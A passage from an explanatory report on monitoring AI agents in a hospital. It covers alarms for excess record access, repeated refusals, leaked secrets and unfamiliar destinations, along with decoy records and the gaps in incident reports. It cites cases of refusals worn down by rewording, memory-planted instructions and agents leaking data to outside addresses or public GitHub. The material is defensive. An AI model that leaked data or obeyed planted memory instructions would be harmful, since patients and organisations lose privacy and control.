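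| A secret in an output | An answer contains an identity number or a database password | Withhold the output if possible, replace any password, and trace every copy |
| A new destination | The agent tries to send data to an unfamiliar address | Hold the message and verify the address through a known contact |

To detect agents that read too much, the hospital should count the fields and patients they access as well as the amount of data. An alarm based on size would have caught Grok Build easily, but it could miss an identity number read along with a potassium result, which adds only a few characters. The normal amount of access also differs by task, because a physician preparing a discharge summary needs far more of the record than one checking a single value.

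An alarm after five refusals would have gone off long before attempt 131 in Quarkslab's test. The count should cover several days and all of a user's sessions, so that starting a new session doesn't reset it. Honest users also get refused and then succeed after rewording a request. If the reviewer finds that the successful request fit the user's role and task, the hospital can restore access and perhaps improve the refusal message.

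Secrets can turn up in places that staff don't think of as outputs. The Claude Code case involved settings files, saved conversations and old versions of files, so the hospital should scan those as well as answers and emails. Staff should replace a leaked password before deleting the file, because somebody may have copied it already. The hospital can't replace a leaked diagnosis, so it has to find out who received it and ask its privacy officer whether the law requires notifying the patient.

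An agent can send data to a new destination on a familiar service. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that agents working for more than 300 organisations posted internal images, including billing records, on GitHub. A list of approved websites that included GitHub would have allowed this. The log therefore needs to record the exact account or folder and whether the public can see it.

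Before anyone clears a suspicious session, the hospital should save the session log and a copy of the agent's memory. It should then remove anything the attacker planted in that memory. UNU reports that the Copilot flaw disclosed in August could let an attacker plant instructions in a user's memory profile that remained after a password change. After a repair, the hospital should try the attack again and keep watching for the same sign.

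Biasini also recommends decoy records. The hospital could add a fake patient record that no real task requires and raise an alarm whenever the agent opens it. This would help detect broad searches, but an administrator looking for one colleague's diagnosis would never open the decoy.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports rarely show how often a control worked. Suppose one hospital's controls stop 9,990 of 10,000 attacks and another's stop 10 of 20. Each hospital has ten successful attacks to report, although the first stopped 99.9% of them and the second only half.

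Meta counted accounts without two-factor authentication that attackers had probably entered after a password reset through the tool, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*. The count leaves out attacked accounts that two-factor authentication protected. It may include some accounts whose owners had reset their own passwords, so the true number of victims could be lower.

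Public cases also over-represent failures that people can see. A researcher can demonstrate that Grok sends data to an outside address, and the owner of a stolen Instagram account can complain. If an agent reads a patient's home address and never repeats it, there may be nothing to report. The number of published cases is therefore weak evidence of which type of failure is most common.

The hospital can fill part of this gap by recording blocked attempts as well as successful ones, though it will still miss attacks that nobody notices. If it also planted a known number of improper requests each month, it could estimate what share of them its controls stop and what share of the rest its staff notice, at least for attacks that resemble the planted ones.
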